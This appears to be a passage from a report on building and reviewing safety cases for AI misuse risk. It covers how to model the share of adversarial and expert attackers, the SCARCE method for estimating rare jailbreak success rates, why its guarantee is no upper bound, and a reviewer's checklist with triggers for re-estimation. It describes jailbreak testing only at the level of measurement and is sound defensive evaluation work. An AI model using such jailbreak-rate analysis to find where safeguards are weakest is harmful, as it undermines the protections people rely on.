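No method discussed so far can estimate what share of attackers belong to a group missing from the records. A developer can still include this share in the calculation as an adjustable number, so that a reviewer can see how much the conclusion depends on it.

Wang, Dong and colleagues (2026), in *SCARCE*, do this for the share of users who are adversarial, which they call η (the Greek letter eta). They assume that other users contribute almost nothing to the risk, so the chance that a random user obtains a harmful answer on a given turn of the conversation is

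η × the success rate of adversarial users on that turn

If adversarial users succeed 10% of the time, raising η from one in 1,000 to one in 100 raises the overall rate from one in 10,000 to one in 1,000. Wang and colleagues chose values of η to represent different scenarios and did not estimate it from real traffic.

The rest of SCARCE estimates rare events with fewer samples. It divides a rare event into a series of more common ones. For example, five steps that each have a 10% chance give an overall chance of one in 100,000. At each step, it keeps the conversations most like jailbreaks, as measured by the internal activations of a model trained to judge safety.

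In tests on Llama-3.1-8B, with another language model as the attacker, the best version of the method differed from the reference rates by 2.6% on average. The reference rates were uncertain by about 28%, so the method's true error could be larger than 2.6%. When the attack style changed, the error rose to about 42% until the researchers recalibrated the method with labelled examples of the new style. A developer could not recalibrate it this way for an attack it had never seen.

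SCARCE also has a mathematical guarantee that a safety case could easily misuse. Under its assumptions, there is at least a 95% chance that the estimate is no more than 20 times the true probability. This limits how far the method can overestimate the risk, but not how far it can underestimate it. A safety case therefore can't use the guarantee as an upper limit on the risk, even though Wang and colleagues call the result an "upper envelope".

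The adjustable share is more useful for a safety case if the developer separates experts from ordinary attackers. Suppose a developer expects ten million accounts and can tolerate five successful dangerous projects. It expects ordinary attackers to complete one and thinks each expert would have a 50% chance of success. The claim then holds only if there are at most eight experts among the ten million accounts.

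Even if the developer would have recognised every expert, finding none in a record of 100,000 accounts rules out, at 95% confidence, only expert shares above 3 in 100,000, or 300 experts in ten million accounts. That is nearly 40 times as many as the claim allows. The developer would need other evidence that experts are rare, or safeguards that reduce an expert's chance of success well below 50%.

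### A reviewer's checklist

A reviewer who sees only the developer's argument may not notice what it omits. Clymer, Gabrieli and colleagues therefore recommend that independent experts write a "risk case", which argues that the system is dangerous, and that the decision-maker read both arguments. The idea comes from Charles Haddon-Cave, who criticised the use of safety cases in his review of the crash of a Nimrod, a British military aircraft. For attack records, these experts could look for a plausible group of attackers missing from the data and calculate how large it would have to be to overturn the claim.

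Reviewers also need to know when a claim expires. *Safety Case Templates for Autonomous Systems* (2021) requires tests to use the same software version that the claim covers, which is demanding for AI services that change often. *The Impact of Operational-Data Fidelity when Assessing Safety-Critical Autonomous-Vehicle Software* summarises research on a partial workaround, in which developers carry over evidence from an earlier version if they can justify that the new one is no worse. A stricter filter may well meet that condition for old attacks, but a more capable model may give attackers more dangerous answers even if their attacks succeed no more often.

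Some triggers for a new estimate can be numerical. In the invented record, if 23 or more of the next 100,000 accounts were above 100, the count would fall outside the forecast range. A single account above 3,500 would be a clearer signal, because under the fitted curve the chance of seeing one in a month is only about 0.5%.

| Item | What the developer should report | Reason to question the claim |
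|---|---|---|
| Unit | Whether one observation is an attempt, an account or an attacker, and how it linked accounts | The claim is about attackers but the data count accounts |
| Score | How it defined and graded the score, and who checked the highest scores | Only an automated judge graded the highest scores |
| Threshold | The level above which it fitted the tail, and the rule it chose in advance | Nearby thresholds give very different forecasts |
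| Independent exceedances | The number above the threshold after grouping shared methods | Only the number of accounts appears |
| Interval | A 95% interval for the forecast, with results for both a power law and a lognormal | The claim gives one number or one curve |
| Back-test | How often forecasts for later weeks were too low, and by how much | All tests used random splits of the same month |
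| Largest extrapolation | How much rarer the forecast event is than any the back-test covered | The forecast concerns one account in a million but the tests stopped at one in 10,000 |
| Hidden component | The largest share of experts the claim can tolerate, and evidence that the true share is lower | The calculation sets the share to zero without explanation |
| Expert testing | The testers' skills, hours and access, and the time to their first success | The testers were less capable than the attackers in the claim, or attacked another version |
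| Triggers for a new estimate | An expiry date, and events such as a new model, a changed safeguard, a public universal jailbreak or a score outside the forecast range | Nobody is responsible for watching for these events |
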